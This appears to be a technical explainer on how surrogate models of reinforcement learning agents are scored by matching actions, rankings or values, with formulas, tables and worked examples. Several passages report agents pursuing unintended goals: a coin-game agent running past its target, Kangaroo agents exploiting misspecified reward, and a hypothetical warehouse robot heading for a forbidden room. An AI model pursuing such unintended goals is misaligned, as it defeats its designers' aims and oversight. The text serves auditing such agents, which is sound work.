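# Judging surrogate models of AI agents by matching actions, rankings or values

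## Agents, surrogates and the three kinds of match

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Agents that play video games, control robots or drive simulated cars usually store what they have learned in a neural network, and people cannot read a plan or a goal directly from the network's numerical weights. Researchers often build a surrogate, a much simpler model that imitates the agent closely enough for people to study it instead. Many surrogates are decision trees, which choose an action by following a series of if-then rules. In their survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Puiutta and Veith (2020) found that most explanation methods mimic and simplify a complex model.

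A surrogate explains an agent only as far as it resembles the agent. Researchers can measure the resemblance by checking whether the two models choose the same actions, rank the available actions in the same order, or give the same estimates of future reward. A surrogate can pass one of these checks and fail another, which matters when someone is using it to find out whether the agent pursues the goal its designers intended.

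### A decision tree for Pong

In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents that work from a list of objects and distances on the screen and pick a move with a small neural network. The researchers converted this network into a decision tree and followed the branch that led to a particular move. The branch depended mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

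This works because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball with a short delay. Over 100,000 frames of play, the heights of the ball and the opponent had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle the steadier cue. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it in play, scores fell to the level of random play, both for these agents and for conventional deep networks that learned from raw images. Heat maps of what mattered to the deep networks had not revealed this reliance on the opponent, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

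An auditor may want to use such a tree to identify the agent's goal. Here the tree pointed to a real weakness, which the test with the invisible opponent confirmed. But a tree copies its network imperfectly, so a suspicious branch may be a quirk of the tree. Even an exact copy would leave the agent's goal uncertain, because it shows only which cue the paddle follows. An agent that aims to return the ball, and uses the opponent to locate it, would move just like an agent that aims to mirror the opponent.

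### States, rewards and values

The measures of resemblance are defined using a few terms from reinforcement learning. A *state* is the situation the agent has to act in, such as a ball approaching high in Pong while the paddle is low. An *action* is a move the agent can make in that state, which in Pong is up, stay or down. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "move up whenever the ball is above the paddle". Some policies assign each action a probability instead. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step. In Pong, it is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 otherwise.

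The *return* is the total reward from a given moment until the end of the episode, which may be one game or one level. Researchers usually apply a *discount*, a factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of discounting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so an agent gets a higher return by reaching it sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

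Returns vary from one game to the next, so the theory uses averages. The *state value* V is the average return from a state onwards if the agent keeps to its policy. If V = 0.6 for the high ball, the return from that point averages 0.6 points. The *action value* Q is the average return if the agent first takes a particular action and then follows its policy. In this invented example, Q might be 0.6 for moving up, −0.2 for staying and −0.7 for moving down. The *advantage* of an action is Q minus V. If the policy moves up here, V is 0.6, so staying has an advantage of −0.8. All these quantities depend on the policy as well as the situation, so the same high ball has a lower state value for a clumsy player.

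### How researchers distil an agent

Policy distillation is the usual way of making a surrogate. Researchers run the agent, record the states it reaches, and label each state with the action the agent chooses there. They then fit a simple model to reproduce these labels with as few mistakes as possible.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), researchers fitted a decision tree to each of several cooperating agents. For each agent, they used 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes, with 50 numbers describing each state. They fitted the trees with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly chooses the question that best separates the labels, then tested how well each tree copied its agent on 20,000 further pairs. Trees with at most 15 questions in a row had about 1,800 branching points, and trees with at most 20 had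 about 4,200. A person can follow one path through a tree of that size but can hardly understand the whole tree.

If the data comes only from the agent's own play, one wrong move by the tree can lead to states that the agent never visited, where the tree has no examples to go by. DAgger, which *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses to build its surrogate, therefore repeatedly lets the tree play, labels the states it reaches with the agent's choices, adds them to the data and fits a new tree.

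*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced a variant called VIPER, which Delfosse and colleagues used for their Pong tree. VIPER also uses the agent's action values. It samples a state more often when there is a larger gap between the state's value and the action value of the worst move. For the invented high ball, this gap is 0.6 − (−0.7) = 1.3. The tree therefore gets more training on states where a mistake could do more harm. Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to obtain trees of fewer than 1,000 nodes that played Pong perfectly from a symbolic description of the screen. Most distillation methods do not use values this way. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) points out that they only minimise the distance between the surrogate's behaviour and the agent's.

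### Matching actions, rankings and values

*Fidelity* is the general term for how closely a surrogate matches its agent, as opposed to how well it performs the task. *Action agreement* is the share of tested states in which the surrogate and agent choose the same action. *Ranking agreement* is how closely the surrogate's ordering of the available actions, from best to worst, matches the agent's. *Value error* is the average difference between the surrogate's value estimates and the agent's.

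The high ball illustrates all three kinds of match. The agent's action values were 0.6 for up, −0.2 for stay and −0.7 for down. A surrogate might estimate 0.3 for up, −0.9 for stay and −0.5 for down. Both models choose up, so their actions agree. Their rankings differ because the surrogate places down above stay. The three estimates are off by 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, for an average value error of 0.4. A published score averages such results over many test states, so the choice of states can change the score.

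Not every pair of models allows every comparison. A tree that outputs only an action has no ranking or values to compare. Some agents also lack action values, because many training methods produce a network that outputs only a probability for each action. For these agents, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as the action value, which a variant of reinforcement learning theory justifies. These values rank the actions, but an action with a probability of one half gets a value of about −0.69, which should not be read as a forecast of points in a game such as Pong.

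### What the word "value" covers

In this literature, "values" concerns reward, not moral values such as honesty or fairness. Even in this narrow sense, the word can refer to an estimate inside the agent, the return the agent actually earns, or whatever the agent pursues in its behaviour.

The internal estimate is a number that part of the agent computes. In actor-critic agents, an actor chooses the actions and a separate critic predicts future reward, and this prediction can be wrong. The return is what the agent actually earns under the intended reward, which researchers measure by letting the agent play and adding up the rewards. The goal of the agent's behaviour is harder to determine, since observers have to infer it from what the agent does. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal the behavioural objective, meaning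 the reward that a capable agent appears to optimise, whether or not its designers intended it.

The critic may not reflect the goal that the agent pursues. Training adjusts the critic to predict the designers' reward, and the actor to choose actions that the critic rates highly. This makes the two agree only in situations that occur during training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a game in which a coin always lay beside the wall at the end of the level. When they later made the wall passable, the agent kept running right, through the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. A surrogate that reproduced this critic perfectly would have led a reader to expect the agent to stop.

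An accurate critic would not solve the problem, because it predicts how much of the intended reward the agent will collect. If the coin is somewhere else and the agent runs past it, the critic assigns low values to the states the agent is heading for.

The reward designers supply can also differ from what they intended. In the game Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to the top floor and rescue a captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to learn to punch monkeys. Such an agent's actor and critic could agree completely even though neither reflects the goal of rescuing the joey. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this fault in the reward from a wrongly learned goal. An agent with a badly specified reward scores highly on that reward, whereas an agent that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly even on the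 reward used to train it.

### Replacing an agent or understanding it

Zhou (2004) showed in *Rule Extraction* that asking a surrogate to match the agent conflicts with asking it to perform well. The paper deals with readable rules that researchers extract from neural networks used for classification. Fidelity is the share of test cases in which the rules give the network's answer, and accuracy is the share in which they give the correct answer. When the network gets a case wrong, the rules cannot both match its answer and be correct. If a network is right in 90 cases out of 100, a perfect copy of it has an accuracy of 90%, while rules that are always right have a fidelity of only 90%.

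Zhou saw no sensible compromise in this dilemma and argued that the choice between accuracy and fidelity should depend on the purpose. Someone who wants a readable model to use instead of the network should judge it by accuracy and ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should do the reverse. Zhou considered replacement the field's main goal and understanding a secondary one, but held that when the goal is understanding, rules more accurate than the network are undesirable because they do not show how the network works.

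Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, extended the argument to agents. If the aim is to understand an agent, a surrogate that generalises better than the agent is "an actively bad result", because it may hide the agent's limitations. In Pong, for example, a tree that tracked the ball would keep playing well after the opponent vanished, and an auditor who relied on it would judge a defective agent to be sound.

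The conflict is also harder to see with agents, because they have no correct answers to compare with, as classifiers do, only a return that very different policies can earn. Small differences also grow, because a single different action can lead the surrogate and the agent into different parts of the game. Bewley describes an experiment in which decision trees copied car-driving policies. The largest trees matched the original actions more than 99.9% of the time on unseen data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Bewley concludes that a surrogate built for understanding is a "scientific instrument", which nobody has any reason to use for driving. That may go slightly too far. An exact copy would earn the agent's return, so a clear gap in either direction is a sign that the copy is not exact, although equal returns are much weaker evidence that it is.

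Recent work still faces the dilemma. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) built surrogates for agents that play two Atari games, and measured fidelity as the share of states in which surrogate and agent choose the same action. In RoadRunner, one decision tree scored higher than its agent with a fidelity of only 54.7%. In MsPacman, a logistic regression reached 82.9% but played badly. The tree's low fidelity is not very surprising, because the method fits surrogates to a small set of states near the boundaries between actions, only 153 in RoadRunner. The tree may be a fine replacement for the agent as a player, but it is wrong about what the agent does in almost half of the states. For a study with human readers, Qian and Zhao then selected a different tree, from MsPacman, partly because it had outperformed its agent,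 which was a reason to doubt that it explained the agent accurately.

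## What one kind of match proves about the others

A surrogate that reproduces an agent's action values exactly also ranks the actions as the agent does, and a surrogate that ranks them in the same order makes the same choice. Neither implication holds in reverse, and both are guaranteed only for exact matches. Most surrogates are approximate, and even a small error in the values can lead to a different choice. Researchers have proved how small the errors must be to guarantee the same choice, and how much return a surrogate can lose when they are larger.

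### Four formulas

Suppose researchers compare the two models on n test states, each offering m actions. Let π(s) be the agent's choice in state s and Q(s, a) its value for action a there. A hat marks the surrogate's counterparts, π̂(s) and Q̂(s, a). Action agreement is then

action agreement = (1/n) Σₛ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)]

where the term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

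A common measure of ranking agreement is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It takes every pair of actions and checks whether both models prefer the same one. If P pairs are in the same order and D pairs are in opposite orders,

τ = (P − D) / (P + D)

This gives 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Small decision trees often assign several actions the same value, and such ties call for a correction. By default SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, calculates

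τ_b = (P − D) / √((P + D + T)(P + D + U))

where T counts the pairs that only the agent's values leave tied and U those that only the surrogate's values leave tied.

The mean squared value error averages the squared differences over all states and actions, so that large errors weigh more heavily:

value error = (1/nm) Σₛ Σₐ (Q̂(s, a) − Q(s, a))²

Cost-weighted disagreement uses the agent's values to price each mismatch. Bastani and colleagues define the cost in a state as the agent's state value minus its value for the action the surrogate picks, which gives an average of

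cost-weighted disagreement = (1/n) Σₛ [V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s))]

If the surrogate picks the agent's action, the loss in return is zero. Otherwise, it is the drop in return from taking the surrogate's action once and then going back to the agent's policy.

### Why the implications do not reverse

If the surrogate's values Q̂ equal the agent's values Q for every action in a state, both rank the actions in the same order and put the same action first. A matching order doesn't guarantee matching values, because multiplying all the agent's values by ten leaves the order unchanged. The surrogate can also choose the same action as the agent but rank the others differently, for example by swapping the second and third.

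The argument assumes that both models choose the action with the highest value and break ties in the same way. An actor-critic agent may violate the first assumption, as the coin-game agent did when it ran past the point its critic rated highest.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) presents training rules that deliberately widen the difference in value between the optimal action and the alternatives, without changing which action is optimal. Two agents trained under different rules of this kind could make identical choices with different action values, and neither would be wrong.

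### Three surrogates in one state

In a hypothetical state with three actions, the agent values them at 10, 9.9 and 2 and chooses the first. The table compares three invented surrogates with this agent.

| Surrogate | Estimates for the three actions | Mean squared error | Same choice? | Kendall's τ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.9, 10, 2 | 0.007 | No | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| B | 50, 49, −100 | 4,511 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
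| C | 10, 2, 9.9 | 41.6 | Yes | 1/3 | 0 |

A has by far the lowest value error, yet it is the only surrogate that chooses the wrong action. The mistake matters little, because the agent values its two best actions almost equally. B has the highest value error but ranks the actions perfectly. B can therefore be used to predict the agent's moves in this state, but its values would mislead a reader into thinking the third action disastrous, when the agent expects a return of 2 from it.

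C matches the agent's choice, but it would mislead an auditor who asked what the agent would do if the first action were unavailable. C predicts the third action, which the agent values at only 2, while A correctly predicts the second. Kendall's τ is the same for both surrogates because each has one pair in the wrong order. It doesn't depend on how far apart the two actions are in value, which is 0.1 for A's pair and 7.9 for C's, or on where the mistake falls in the ranking, though only A's changes which action comes first.

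With more actions, τ is an even weaker guide to whether a surrogate chooses the agent's action. The full Atari action set has 18 actions. A surrogate that swaps the best two and orders the rest correctly has a τ of 0.987, although it never chooses the agent's action. One that ranks the best action first and reverses the other 17 always chooses the agent's action and has a τ of −0.78.

Ties can also distort the comparison. A researcher might score a tree that outputs only an action by coding the chosen action as 1 and the other two as 0. If the choice is right, the tree's tie-corrected τ in the three-action state is 0.82, well above C's 1/3, because the tree leaves the second and third actions unranked while C ranks them wrongly.

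### State values need a model

Some surrogates reproduce only state values. In the three-action example, a state value of 10 says how much return the agent expects but not which action will earn it. To get from state values to a choice, one also needs a model of the environment, meaning the reward for each action and the states to which it may lead. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, give the rule for choosing an action this way. It picks the action a that maximises

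R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where R is the expected reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

A surrogate can match an agent's state values perfectly and still disagree with it about every action. Suppose the left door leads to a room worth 5 and the right door leads to a room worth 3, with no reward on the way. A surrogate with these values goes left if its map is correct, but right if its map swaps the two rooms.

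Some agents do choose their actions this way. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) analyses a method used in navigation that learns only state values and scores each action with a predictive model. The paper constructs a case in which errors in these scores keep the agent's losses permanently above zero. A surrogate for such an agent would have to match the predictive model as well as the values.

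### How much value error a choice can withstand

The action gap g of a state is the agent's value for its best action minus its value for the second-best. The surrogate is certain to choose the same action if its error on every action in that state is smaller than g/2. To see why, let a* be the agent's choice and a any other action. Then

Q̂(s, a*) > Q(s, a*) − g/2 ≥ Q(s, a) + g/2 > Q̂(s, a)

The outer inequalities hold because every estimate is off by less than g/2, and the middle one holds because the agent's values for the two actions are at least g apart. The surrogate therefore rates a* above every alternative. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) proves this for any number of actions. By the same reasoning, the surrogate reproduces the agent's whole ranking if every error is below half the smallest difference between any two of the agent's values.

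In the three-action state, the values of the best and second-best actions differ by 0.1, so errors below 0.05 cannot change the choice. A's errors of 0.1 exceed that threshold. The threshold cannot be raised, because underestimating the best action by slightly more than 0.05 and overestimating the second-best by the same amount would reverse their order. Larger errors don't always change the choice, though. B's smallest error is 39.1, but B still chooses correctly because its errors happen to leave the best action ranked first.

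The condition gives a minimum level of action agreement for a whole set of test states. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the two models can disagree only in states where the gap is at most 2ε. For example, if the largest error is 0.05 and 8% of the test states have a gap of 0.1 or less, action agreement is at least 92%.

An average error gives a weaker guarantee, because it can be small even when the errors in a few states are large. If every action gap is at least g, the share of states where the surrogate chooses a different action is at most 2/g times the average across states of each state's largest error. With an average of 0.01 and gaps of at least 0.2, the surrogate could still choose a different action in up to 10% of states. Readers can infer little about actions from a published value error unless the researchers also report the agent's action gaps.

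*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains that as the gap grows, a wrong choice becomes less likely but loses more value. If the aim is to preserve performance, this is an argument for weighting each disagreement by the value it loses. Action agreement would count A's confusion of 10 with 9.9 the same as a confusion of 10 with 2.

When actions are continuous, as steering angles are, there is no second-best action, so the gap has no direct equivalent. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) instead considers how sharply the value falls as the action moves away from the best one. The sharper the fall, the less a given error in the value estimates can reduce the return.

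### From value error to lost return

If a surrogate's estimates are all within ε of the agent's values, the action it chooses in any one state is worth at most 2ε less than the best action. At worst, it underestimates the best action by ε and overestimates the chosen one by ε. It can make such mistakes in one state after another, and Singh and Yee worked out how much value it can lose in total.

Let L be the largest loss from any starting state. The first choice costs at most 2ε. From the next state onwards, the surrogate can again lose at most L, which the discount reduces to γL. So L ≤ 2ε + γL, and therefore

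L ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

The corresponding limit for state values is 2γε/(1 − γ). It is slightly lower because an exact model has no error in the immediate rewards, only in the discounted future values. If the model's rewards are off by up to δ, the numerator becomes 2γε + 2δ.

Singh and Yee's theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, an endless task with a discount factor below 1, and a surrogate that always picks the action it values most. The error limit ε must hold in every state, including states outside any test set. The theorem also compares the estimates with an optimal policy's values, and a trained agent rarely has an optimal policy. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give the same limit for estimates of any policy's state values, so it also applies to an imperfect agent. This version limits how much worse the surrogate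 can perform than the agent, but the surrogate may also perform better.

The limit is often too loose to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.1 allows a loss of 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same error allows a loss of 20, twice the agent's expected return in the three-action state.

Actual losses can be much smaller, because the calculation assumes the worst possible mistake at every step and ignores the action gap. Farahmand (2011) tested this in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* on a 500-state chain with a discount factor γ of 0.95, using an algorithm that improves its value estimates round by round. After k rounds, the value error had shrunk in proportion to γᵏ, but the lost return had shrunk roughly in proportion to γ^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 rounds reduce the value error by a factor of 13 and the lost return by a factor of about 115.

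Farahmand's explanation is that few states have a gap close to zero. Suppose the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ, where c and ζ are constants and a larger ζ means fewer states have small gaps. For two actions, the lost return is then at most a constant times ε^(1+ζ), where ε is the value error and the constant depends partly on the distribution of visited states. If ζ = 1, halving the value error cuts this limit to a quarter. Kolomeytsev obtains similar rates for agents that combine state values with a model, and uses a one-step problem to prove that the exponent cannot be improved.

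Even a small loss of return does not guarantee similar behaviour. Singh and Yee point out that when the only objective is to reach a goal, heavy discounting can make a policy that reaches it and one that never does almost equal in value. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away adds less than 0.00003 to the return, so a surrogate that left out the goal would have only a tiny value error at the start.

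### From disagreements to lost return

Singh and Yee's limit starts from errors in the surrogate's values, which many surrogates do not have. Kakade and Langford proved an equation that needs only the surrogate's actions, known as the performance difference lemma. If J is the average return from the start of the task,

J(π̂) − J(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

Here A(s, a) is the agent's advantage for the surrogate's action, and E is an average over the states the surrogate visits, with later states discounted. Dividing by 1 − γ turns the average into a total.

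The proof follows the surrogate through an episode. At each step, the reward plus γ times the agent's value for the next state, minus the agent's value for the current state, equals on average the advantage of the surrogate's move. In the discounted sum of these terms, every state value except the starting state's is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The starting state's value is the agent's expected return, so the sum is on average the surrogate's return minus the agent's.

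If the agent always picks the same action in a given state, that action has an advantage of zero. Only disagreements then contribute to the sum, and each contributes its loss in value with the sign reversed. Bastani and colleagues give an equivalent result for a task with a fixed length of T steps and no discounting, where the lost return is exactly T times the average disagreement on the surrogate's own path, weighted by loss in value. If the agent is imperfect, the surrogate's move is sometimes better than the agent's, which makes the loss negative and can cancel the loss from a bad move elsewhere. An average near zero may therefore hide large disagreements in both directions.

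Action agreement gives no comparable equation. A surrogate that agrees with the agent on 99% of 1,000 steps differs on ten, and those ten may lose no reward or ruin the episode. Agreement alone guarantees only that the total loss is at most the number of disagreements times the loss from the worst one. Bastani and colleagues give the example of balancing a pole on a cart, where one mistake at a critical moment forfeits all later reward. The loss from a single mistake can then grow with the length of the task, and the limit on the total loss grows with the square of the length. If the surrogate is accurate in the critical states, their analysis, which weights mistakes by the reward they lose, gives a limit that grows only in proportion to the length.

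The lemma applies to states that the surrogate visits. Measuring lost value only along the agent's path can miss mistakes that lose a lot of value in states the agent never reaches. Kakade and Langford describe a related problem, which they call "measure mismatch", where small average advantages on one policy's path do not guarantee small ones on another's. Their remedy during training is to start from a wider range of states, and tests of a surrogate should likewise include states beyond the agent's path.

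### The corridor

Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which action agreement favours the worse of two surrogates. Imagine a corridor with positions numbered from −9 on the left to 9 on the right. The agent starts at 0 and has 30 steps. A trapdoor at position −8 leads down to a reward of 30, and the right end pays 29.5. The left end pays nothing. The episode is over once the agent reaches either end or goes through the trapdoor, and later rewards are not discounted. (In the paper's notation, k = 9, T = 30 and α = 0.5.)

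The agent walks left to −8, goes down and collects 30. One surrogate always goes left. It follows the agent's route as far as the trapdoor, walks past it and earns 0. The other surrogate always goes right and earns 29.5.

Each surrogate passes through ten positions. The left-going surrogate differs from the agent only at −8, so its action agreement is 90%. The right-going surrogate differs at every position from 0 to 8 and matches the agent only at 9, where just one action is available, so its agreement is 10%. Bastani and colleagues divide by the full 30 steps and give disagreement rates of 1/30 and 29/30, which rank the surrogates in the same order.

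Weighting each disagreement by the return it loses reverses that order. The left-going surrogate loses the entire 30 when it misses the trapdoor. The right-going surrogate's first eight disagreements, at positions 0 to 7, lose nothing, because the agent could still turn round and reach the trapdoor in time. Only the step from 8 to 9 commits the surrogate to the smaller reward and loses 0.5. Averaged over the 30 steps, the cost-weighted disagreement is 1 for the left-going surrogate and about 0.017 for the right-going one. Multiplying these figures by 30 gives the lost returns of 30 and 0.5, as the lemma requires.

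The result depends on which states researchers test. On the agent's own path, from 0 to −8, the right-going surrogate disagrees with the agent at all nine positions. None of these disagreements loses any reward, because a single step to the right still leaves time to come back. The surrogate therefore gets a perfect score on lost reward with 0% action agreement. It would still get a perfect score if the right end gave no reward and the surrogate lost the whole 30, because the step that loses the reward happens at position 8, which the agent never visits.

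If the surrogate is meant to replace the agent, weighting each mismatch on the surrogate's own path by the value it loses gives the right result, since 29.5 is much better than 0. VIPER builds on this idea.

However, someone who wants to know what the agent is pursuing cannot conclude from a low cost that the surrogate has the same destination, let alone the same goal. This is an inference from the corridor example, not a result in the paper. Cost weighting favours the surrogate that heads for the opposite end from the agent. Its cost is low because, by the agent's values, the right end is almost as good a place to finish as the trapdoor.

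Cost could easily mislead an auditor here. Suppose the corridor is in a warehouse, the trapdoor leads to a room the robot was not meant to enter, and the right end is the loading bay where its designers wanted it to go. A faulty reward is slightly higher for the forbidden room. The right-going surrogate would show the robot heading for the loading bay, and its low cost would make it look trustworthy. The left-going surrogate has the worst possible cost, but it at least shows which way the robot sets off. A surrogate's cost, whether high or low, therefore does not prove whether it is right about where the agent is heading.

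## What actions, rankings and values can reveal about a goal

An auditor cannot uniquely determine the reward an agent pursues, even from a surrogate that reproduces the agent's actions, rankings or values perfectly in every state. Different rewards can lead to the same actions, the same rankings and sometimes the same values. How many rewards remain possible depends on which of these the surrogate matches.

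### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked which rewards make an observed policy optimal, meaning that no other policy earns a higher return. They found that many rewards do. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because all policies earn the same return.

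For rewards that depend only on the state, Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives Ng and Russell's exact condition. If a₁ is the agent's action in state s and a is any other action, then

Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V is the agent's state value under the candidate reward. The immediate reward drops out because it is the same for every action. For a fixed policy, V is a weighted sum of rewards, so doubling a reward that meets the condition gives another that meets it, and so does adding two such rewards together. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives most clearly. This gives a single answer, but nothing in the behaviour shows that it is the right one.

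### Potential shaping

Designers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, for example for getting closer to a target. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a type of bonus that never changes which policies are optimal. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted rise in potential to the reward for each step:

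R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the potential of every state after the first is added once and subtracted once, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The return of every policy that starts there changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. By the same reasoning, the state value and every action value in a state s shift by −Φ(s), so the advantages do not change.

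### What each perfect match leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward can't be detected even with unlimited data of a given kind. The table applies their results to a perfect surrogate. They did not treat rankings separately, but rankings are computed from action values, so any reward change that doesn't affect those values doesn't affect the rankings either. Rankings are also unaffected by reward shaping and by the reward's scale.

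| What the surrogate reproduces | Changes to the reward that the auditor cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| The full ranking in each state | At least shaping, multiplication by a positive number and redistribution |
| Action probabilities, if they follow a known formula | Shaping and redistribution |
| Action values | Redistribution |

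The first row leaves the most freedom. Someone could give every state an arbitrary new value, set the rewards so that the best actions achieve that value, and make every other action fall short by any amount. One action could fall short by 0.001 and another by 1,000, so knowing the best actions doesn't reveal how the others rank.

Redistribution affects rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. Suppose a button turns on a green or a red light with equal probability, and the lights have no further consequences. A reward of 2 for green and 0 for red gives the button an action value of 1, and so does a reward of 0 for green and 2 for red. If someone rewires the button to always turn on the red light, pressing it is worth 0 under the first reward and 2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that when an action's outcomes change in this way, the earlier action values place no limit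 on its new average reward.

### Recovering a reward from action values

Action values leave so little open because an auditor can calculate the reward from them. An action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here R(s, a) is the average immediate reward, and E is the average over possible next states. Rearranging gives

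R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

If the agent always takes the action it values most, V(s′) is the highest action value in s′. The auditor also needs the discount factor and the probabilities of the next states.

An invented agent can stay in its room or move to the other one, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In the left room it values staying at 0.5 and moving at 1. In the right room it values staying at 2 and moving at 0.5. Each room's state value is the higher of its two action values, so the state values are 1 and 2. An action's reward is its value minus the discounted value of the room it leads to. The reward for staying in the right room is therefore 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the same calculation gives 0 for the other three actions.

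The calculation magnifies errors. If every value is within ε of the truth, the recovered reward can be off by up to (1 + γ)ε. With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to a value of 100. A 1% error in these values could shift the recovered reward by 1.99, almost twice the true reward.

Inverting even exact values recovers only the reward that those values predict. An auditor who inverted a perfect copy of the coin-game agent's critic would recover the designers' reward, but not the goal that the agent was following.

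### False alarms

Suppose the designers shape the reward in the two-room example, with a potential of −4 for the left room and 1 for the right.

| Room and action | Original reward | Original action value | Shaped reward | Shaped action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Left, move | 0 | 1 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Right, stay | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right, move | 0 | 0.5 | −3 | −0.5 |

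Every reward and every action value has changed, but moving is still better in the left room and staying in the right. If one set of action values belonged to the agent and the other to its surrogate, action agreement would be 100% and Kendall's τ would be 1 in both rooms. The mean squared value error would be 8.5, more than the square of any value in the original table. An auditor might also notice that the left room has a shaped value of 5 and the right room has 1, and wrongly conclude that the agent prefers the left room.

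A high value error between two models with the same preferences over actions is a false alarm, and it can arise without any difference in reward. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping bonuses with one that receives none but whose initial action values already include the potential. Both make the same updates throughout training, so their values always differ by the potential. Under a broad class of rules for choosing actions, their behaviour is indistinguishable.

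A difference due to shaping can still matter later, because the bonus cancels out only for the discount factor used to design it. If γ rises to 0.9 in the two-room example and the rewards stay as they are, the original reward still favours the right room. The shaped reward now favours the left room, whichever room the agent starts in. Staying on the left earns 2 per step, for a total value of 20, while moving right and staying there is worth only 9. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses this dependence to narrow down the possible rewards. It shows that, for agents that choose with a known kind of randomness, observing behaviour under the same reward with two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, reduces the ambiguity.

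### Missed differences

The opposite error is to miss a difference, because the surrogate matches the agent in every test state but would pursue something different elsewhere. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give an example with three destinations in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, as long as A is available. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

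Action agreement would miss this difference if A were available in every test state. Ranking agreement would reveal it in a state with a door to each destination, because the second and third doors would be in a different order. But rankings can miss other differences. Suppose one model values A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0, and another at 3, 1 and 0. Both rank the three doors identically. A fourth door that leads to A or C with equal probability is worth 1.5 in both models, so the first ranks B above this gamble and the second ranks it below. A researcher comparing rankings would find this difference only by including the gamble among the test states, but the values of the original three doors already show it.

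Tests are likely to miss differences when their states come only from the agent's own play. Skalse and colleagues show that in states an optimal agent never visits, the reward can be almost anything that does not make going there worthwhile. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly shows that for agents that choose with some randomness, the reward for steps the agent never takes can be anything. Adding more states from the agent's own play therefore does not help. An auditor who suspects a particular wrong goal needs states in which that goal and the intended reward call for different actions.

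An agent's beliefs about its surroundings are another source of uncertainty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible when conditions change and the agent's internal model of the world is only partly known. Two agents with the same reward could act differently after such a change because they expect different consequences.

### When probabilities show strength of preference

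An agent that chooses the left door 73% of the time and the right door 27% of the time seems to prefer the left door slightly. To turn the percentages into a difference in value, an auditor has to assume something about how the agent chooses. A common assumption is the Boltzmann model, in which

log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

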